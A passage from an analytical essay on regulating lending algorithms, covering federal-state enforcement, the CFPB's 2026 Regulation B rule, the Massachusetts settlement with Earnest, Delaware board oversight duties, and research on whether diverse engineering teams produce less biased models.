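Johnson and colleagues want federal and state regulators to agree on a uniform "floor" of standards for algorithms in consumer finance, and on which of them has primary responsibility. States could set stricter standards and would keep the power to enforce their own laws, including against national banks. The CFPB could set the federal minimum, but Johnson and colleagues note that "personnel matters just as much as institutional capacity", and that new leadership could lose interest. They therefore want the states involved, because they see state regulators as quicker to act and as a counterweight to sudden changes in Washington.

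The arrangement requires federal and state officials to agree on a floor, but the essay argues that states should keep their powers because those officials may disagree. It does not explain what would happen if federal regulators refused to set a floor or set a very low one.

A more unusual proposal is an "industrial policy" for underwriting technology, in which the government would steer developers toward models it can regulate and reform instead of punishing harm after it occurs. The essay does not specify the means, such as subsidies, licensing or technical standards. Its most concrete suggestion is in a footnote citing Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who would require firms to isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables". One way to do this is to include race when building the model, so that shopping habits or addresses do not act as proxies for it, and then to score every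 applicant as if they were of the same race. This requires data on race, which most lenders outside the mortgage market do not have.

The boldest proposal is a formal rule that would restrict algorithms in consumer credit and forbid them for some uses. Johnson and colleagues present it as a departure from other scholars, who mostly want to fix opaque models. Taken literally, the rule could cover even an ordinary credit score, which is also the product of an algorithm. Johnson and colleagues presumably mean machine learning, but they never identify the uses they would ban.

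The rest of the essay suggests at least three possible limits. A regulator could ban models that nobody can explain, although such models are already hard to use lawfully because lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal. A ban on certain data, such as social media contacts, would be easier to enforce. The regulator could instead forbid lenders to use algorithms to find people who will pay the most in fees, which would deal most directly with predatory inclusion. Any of these limits might send some applicants back to loan officers or conventional scores, which have biases of their own, and the essay does not compare that risk with the risk of leaving the algorithms in use.

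In the conclusion, Johnson and colleagues call for collaboration between state and federal regulators and for early measures to promote "accountability, transparency, and explainability", but they do not mention the ban. They make a fairly clear case for keeping state enforcement, but a legislator who wanted to enact the ban would have to write it from scratch.

### Disparate impact after the federal retreat

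Johnson and colleagues' warning in the essay that federal regulators might "weaken enforcement of disparate impact standards" has held up better than their forecast about the charter. They had seen a small example of this in 2018, when Congress struck down the CFPB's guidance on discrimination in car loans. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

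The CFPB followed with a proposal that November and published the final rule on 22 April 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule removes the effects test, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups they have underserved.

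The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs had challenged the rule before it took effect. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) lists SolasAI as a plaintiff. SolasAI sells software for finding and reducing bias in credit models, and would presumably lose business if lenders no longer feared disparate impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction and that written arguments are scheduled to run into January 2027, so the rule remains in force for now. The judge does not have to defer to the CFPB's reading of ECOA, for the same reason that the OCC could no longer count on deference about banking.

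For now, a lender whose model approves 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of another is unlikely to face CFPB action on those figures alone. Johnson and colleagues expected preemption to create this gap, but it opened because a federal agency gave up a legal theory, which does not stop states from applying their own laws.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

Massachusetts has done so. On 10 July 2025 its Attorney General's Office (2025) announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. The office said that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. It objected especially to Earnest's use of the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans, in refinancing student loans. The office alleged that this variable was more likely to penalize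 Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. The dispute is the same as the one over Upstart and Howard University, except that a regulator brought this one.

In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleges that Earnest misinformed applicants about why it rejected them. Employees picked reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times left out educational variables the models used. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. When a later system failed to produce a specific reason, it passed the case to an employee who could not see why the model had rejected the applicant. Earnest denied breaking any law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

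The case involves AI less than the announcement suggests. The refinancing model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people chose, and Earnest removed the cohort default rate from it in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could also overrule the model. The Fordham essay's concerns apply most closely to a separate model for new student loans. The office alleged that Earnest designed that model at least partly to replicate earlier underwriting decisions, which would have carried the underwriters' arbitrary choices into the software.

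Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models every year for compliance with fair lending law, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. It must also keep an inventory of the algorithms, training data and settings behind each model, and set up an internal team to oversee them. These terms are much more specific than anything in the essay. The case also shows why inspection matters, since the allegations rely on internal messages and model details that no borrower could have seen.

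The new federal rule weakens one of the state's two legal grounds. The attorney general argued that using the cohort default rate violated ECOA, and therefore state consumer protection law, and that it was also independently unfair under state law. The second ground does not depend on the CFPB, but its reach is uncertain because Earnest settled before a judge could rule on it.

### The essay's influence and Johnson's later proposals

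None of these events is good evidence that the essay influenced policy. New York sued the OCC two years before the essay appeared, and Johnson and her colleagues took several of their arguments from the state's complaint. The appeals court decided the case on standing, without reaching the question they cared about. The Earnest settlement resembles what they asked for, but state officials had their own reasons to want tested models and honest notices. Citations by other scholars wouldn't show that a regulator acted on the argument either.

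Johnson continued to call for regulators to work together after she joined the CFTC. In January 2024, when the agency's staff asked for public comments on AI in derivatives markets, she proposed heavier penalties for people who intentionally use AI to commit fraud or manipulate markets. She also proposed a task force through which the CFTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the CFPB and other federal financial regulators would share information about AI. The essay's plan had also relied on the states to act when federal regulators would not, but the agencies she listed were all federal.

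## Board oversight and the inclusion of women in AI development

A lender can examine its own models without waiting for regulators to agree. In *Automating the Risk of Bias*, Johnson argues that corporate law already requires the lender's directors to make sure it does so. The article came out of a symposium where, on 2 November 2018, Johnson spoke on the panel "Women as Counsel and Gatekeepers" with a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, according to the George Washington Law Review's *Women and Corporate Governance* (2018). Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so that court largely decides what their directors must do.

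### From the board's duty to the development team

State law puts the board of directors in charge of a company's decisions. Courts mostly defer to the board, but it must have effective policies and procedures for managing known risks. Johnson reasons that directors and senior managers of a firm that uses ADM platforms must therefore watch for the litigation, reputation, compliance and regulatory risks that algorithms bring. One bad lending model could create all four risks. Rejected applicants might sue, the press might report it, the firm might discover that it had broken ECOA, and a regulator might open an investigation.

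Johnson suggests that the governance reforms firms adopted after the 2008 financial crisis could help. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act made large bank holding companies set up board risk committees, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to have their models tested by people who had not built them. Independent testing would suit a lending algorithm well, since a reviewer who did not build the model has less reason to defend its features and more reason to try alternatives. A committee is a weaker safeguard. Lehman Brothers had a finance and risk committee, but it was meeting only twice a year shortly before the bank collapsed.

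Johnson cites evidence that mixed teams may find and reduce risks better than uniform ones because they overcome confirmation, commitment, overconfidence and relational biases more easily. At a lender, confirmation bias might lead developers to look only for results that favor their model. Commitment bias would keep them defending it because they had spent a year on it, and overconfidence would lead them to skip a test. Relational bias is presumably the reluctance to challenge a colleague or friend. Johnson concludes that bringing more women into the design, training and oversight of learning algorithms would weaken these biases and so reduce the company's risk.

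This argument uses "bias" to mean both a team's cognitive errors of judgment and a model's unfair differences in how it treats people. A modest, careful team could still train a model on files that reflect decades of discrimination. Much of Johnson's concern about lending is about race, but adding women to a team would not necessarily bring in anyone who knew how lenders had treated Black or Latino borrowers.

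### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Delaware lawyers call directors' duty to monitor their company "Caremark", after a 1996 decision about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. He called a claim for failing to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

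The Delaware Supreme Court set out the present test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In either case the shareholder must show bad faith, which means roughly that the directors knew they were neglecting their job and were not merely careless.

Procedure makes these suits harder still. Because the claim belongs to the company, a shareholder must usually persuade a judge at the outset that the board could not decide fairly whether to sue its own members, and must do so without a general power to demand evidence. Shareholders can ask to inspect some company records first, but in 2025 Delaware limited that right mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. These would rarely include an engineer's message about a suspicious gap in approval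 rates. Massachusetts built its case against Earnest partly on internal messages, which it could get as a regulator.

The claims have had more success since 2019. That June, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety, which the court considered "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream. By the same reasoning, fair lending law is arguably mission critical for a company that only makes loans. But a lender's directors who receive a yearly fair lending report, even a superficial one, have more of a system than Blue Bell's board did, and probably enough to avoid liability.

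Delaware judges also distinguish illegal conduct from bad business judgment. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, because the shareholders were essentially complaining about a business risk that turned out badly. Of Johnson's four risks, the oversight duty most clearly covers compliance. A board that underestimates the bad publicity from a lawful model is unlikely to be liable. The CFPB's removal of the effects test from Regulation B therefore weakens the board's duty too, since under the agency's reading unequal approval rates alone no longer violate federal credit law, though some compliance risk remains under state law.

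*Duty and Diversity* (Brummer and Strine, 2021) supports Johnson's starting point. Chris Brummer and Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as Delaware's chief justice, argue that directors must take active steps to ensure their company complies with civil rights and antidiscrimination laws. They add that the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess honest and informed decisions, protects boards that choose to go further. Boards would thus have ample legal room to follow Johnson's advice, but would rarely face consequences for ignoring it.

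A later court decision supports Johnson's inclusion of senior managers. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, that corporate officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. The executive who runs a lending program is much more likely than a director to hear that its model is going wrong.

Even a successful suit would do little for borrowers, because any damages normally go to the company. The board's task is to protect the firm, which may benefit from practices that harm borrowers. If a lawful model finds people who will struggle with a loan but keep paying, its revenue may easily exceed the expected cost of lawsuits and bad press. Earnest settled for $2.5 million, which is a small sum for a large lender. Board oversight can make a firm take existing law more seriously, but it is a poor substitute for that law.

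### Mixed teams and their decisions

Research on boards gives some support to Johnson's claim about mixed groups. According to the Academy of Management, Kris Byron of Georgia State University and Corinne Post of Villanova University found that adding women to a board had a positive effect on its monitoring and its involvement in strategy. In their 2015 paper, which combined the results of 140 studies, they found almost no relationship between women on boards and a company's stock market performance, but a slightly positive one with accounting returns.

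A board seat also does not guarantee influence. Byron told the Academy of Management that other directors often sideline women and minority directors and don't really listen to them. The same could happen to the only woman on a team of engineers, especially if she is junior and the model is already behind schedule.

Brummer and Strine describe the research on diversity and financial performance as a "mixed picture", but good enough for a board to rely on. That standard is sensible for business decisions, which directors often make on incomplete evidence, but too low for the claim that mixed teams build fairer models. Much of the popular evidence, including McKinsey's widely quoted 2015 report, is correlational, and *The Role of Gender Diversity* (2018) cautions that correlations do not establish cause. Successful companies may find it easier to recruit women.

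Experiments avoid that problem. In a 2006 study, the psychologist Samuel Sommers had six-person mock juries discuss the trial of a Black defendant. Racially mixed juries talked longer and covered more of the facts than all-white ones. White jurors also made fewer factual errors in mixed groups, so the benefit did not come only from what the Black jurors contributed. Johnson has a similar mechanism in mind, but her proposal concerns gender and technical work rather than race and jury discussion.

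In 2024 Lukas Wallrich and colleagues combined more than 600 reports on diversity and performance across many kinds of team. Demographic diversity was positively related to performance, but the correlation was below 0.1, which they called insubstantial. Because this is an average, diversity may still help a good deal with some tasks and hinder others. Finding bias in a model might be one of the tasks where it helps, but that needs separate evidence.

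### An experiment with 400 engineers

In the most direct test, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine learning engineers each build an algorithm for the same task. Roughly four-fifths were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded assignment. The others were freelancers with more experience. Women made up 29 percent of the engineers.

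Each engineer had to predict people's math scores from the biographical details on a job application. The training data came from an international survey of adult skills, which included a standardized test, so the researchers knew everyone's real score. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions. Some test cases differed only in gender, which showed directly whether an algorithm treated men and women differently.

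The researchers assigned the engineers at random to one of four conditions:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Unrepresentative sample | A plain reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Unrepresentative sample | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample |

Another abstract of *Biased Programmers?* calls the unrepresentative sample a "dataset of convenience", consisting of people who fit common expectations about who is good at math. Within each condition, the researchers also varied the engineers' incentives to perform well.

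Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the biased predictions. One-third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who received it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms performed worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

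Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased code than men, the comparison that matters most for Johnson's argument. They also found no evidence of less biased code from minority engineers or from engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers. The result for minorities is weak evidence about Black and Latino engineers, who were only about 5 percent of the sample. The result for women is based on more than a hundred people, so a large difference is unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one.

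Gender did affect the pattern of errors. Two men's algorithms were more likely to make the same mistakes than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. If two sets of errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the errors of their average have a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. In a hypothetical example, averaging leaves 90 percent of the original variance if the correlation is 0.8 and 60 percent if it is 0.2.

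However, averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If a man's algorithm and a woman's both score female applicants five points too low, their average is also five points too low. The finding therefore supports mixed teams as a way to get more accurate predictions, but it only weakly supports them as a way to get fairer ones. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, gave readers a different impression, although the story acknowledged that individual engineers were about equally biased across race and gender.

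Johnson could not have used these results. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the experiment in June 2019, but the summary appeared almost a year after the George Washington Law Review posted her article online in January 2020. The experiment also leaves part of her theory untested. The engineers worked alone, and the researchers formed "teams" afterward by averaging predictions, so no engineer could ask a colleague whether the training data left out women who were good at math.

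### Biased data and the people who choose it

One objection to Johnson's remedy is that it changes the developers when the main problem is the data. Amazon's hiring program would have learned from the same mostly male résumés even if women had written the code. The experiment strengthens this objection, since better data reduced bias far more than any characteristic of the engineers did.

The best reply is that people choose the data, what a model should predict, and how to test it. In the experiment, the researchers had made all these choices before the engineers began. In a lending firm, someone decides whether to predict default or profit, whether to throw out incomplete records, and whether to compare approval rates between groups before launch. A team that made better choices at this stage could prevent bias that better coding would not remove later.

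This reply shows that the people who build a model affect it, but not that women would choose differently from men. Executives may also make the most important choices. An engineer told to maximize profit cannot easily decide to minimize defaults instead, whatever her background. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign engineers at random to mixed and single-sex teams, let them choose their own data and target, and compare the models, but no such experiment seems to exist.

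Later research has looked at programmers' attitudes as well as their demographics. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, argue that most work on AI bias deals with data and technical fixes and neglects the programmer. They studied how views on social responsibility and social dominance affect programmers' intention to correct bias. Attitudes may well predict that intention better than gender does, but intending to correct bias does not guarantee a fairer model.

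The experiment suggests some cheaper first steps for a board. With their current staff, directors could pay for more representative data, reward engineers for accuracy across the whole population, and check that people follow technical guidance. Boards have good reasons to hire more women as engineers, including fairness to women, but there is little evidence that doing so would make lending models less biased.

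### Reception and the rules since 2019

The article does not appear to have drawn a direct published rebuttal, and its influence is hard to trace. Many writers on gender bias in AI recommend more diverse development teams, but the idea was common before Johnson wrote, so they may not have taken it from her. Her audience may have been limited because the article appeared in an issue on women in corporate leadership, the *George Washington Law Review*'s Vol. 87, No. 5, which computer scientists would have had little reason to read. Hers is the only one of the issue's eight papers whose title refers to automation.

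The legal climate for board diversity rules has become less favorable since the symposium. At the time, California had just passed a law requiring public companies based there to have women on their boards. In *All on Board?*, the foreword to the symposium issue, Fairfax wrote that the law could significantly increase board diversity. A Los Angeles court struck it down in May 2022 for violating the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Nasdaq's rule, which asked listed companies to have at least two diverse directors or explain why they did not, lasted until December 2024, when a federal appeals court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had exceeded its authority by approving it.

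Brummer and Strine warned in 2021 that many of these measures faced serious constitutional challenges, and noted that nearly all of them applied only to boards and excluded private companies. None would have placed women on the teams that train lending models, so the measures' collapse removes some outside pressure on companies but leaves Johnson's main proposal voluntary, as it was before.

Johnson proposed including women in AI development as a way to reduce a company's risks, but doing so can also create risks that directors must manage. Federal employment law generally forbids choosing an engineer because of her sex, and in 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard when they sue for discrimination. Recruiting from a wider pool is much safer than giving women preference. Fairfax (2026) argues that both adopting and dismantling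 diversity programs create legal, reputational and workforce risks, and that boards should handle those risks through ordinary risk oversight.

Boards are paying more attention to AI. The advisory firm ISS-Corporate reported in 2025 that roughly a third of large US companies disclosed some board oversight of AI. Consultants now sell boards advice on AI. In a commentary in Fortune (2026), KPMG promotes AI governance principles that it wrote with the business school INSEAD, and urges leaders to include AI in every discussion of growth, competitiveness, capital allocation, risk and resilience. The principles are voluntary, and a company can truthfully disclose that its board oversees AI even if no director has asked how many applicants its lending model rejects or who those applicants are.
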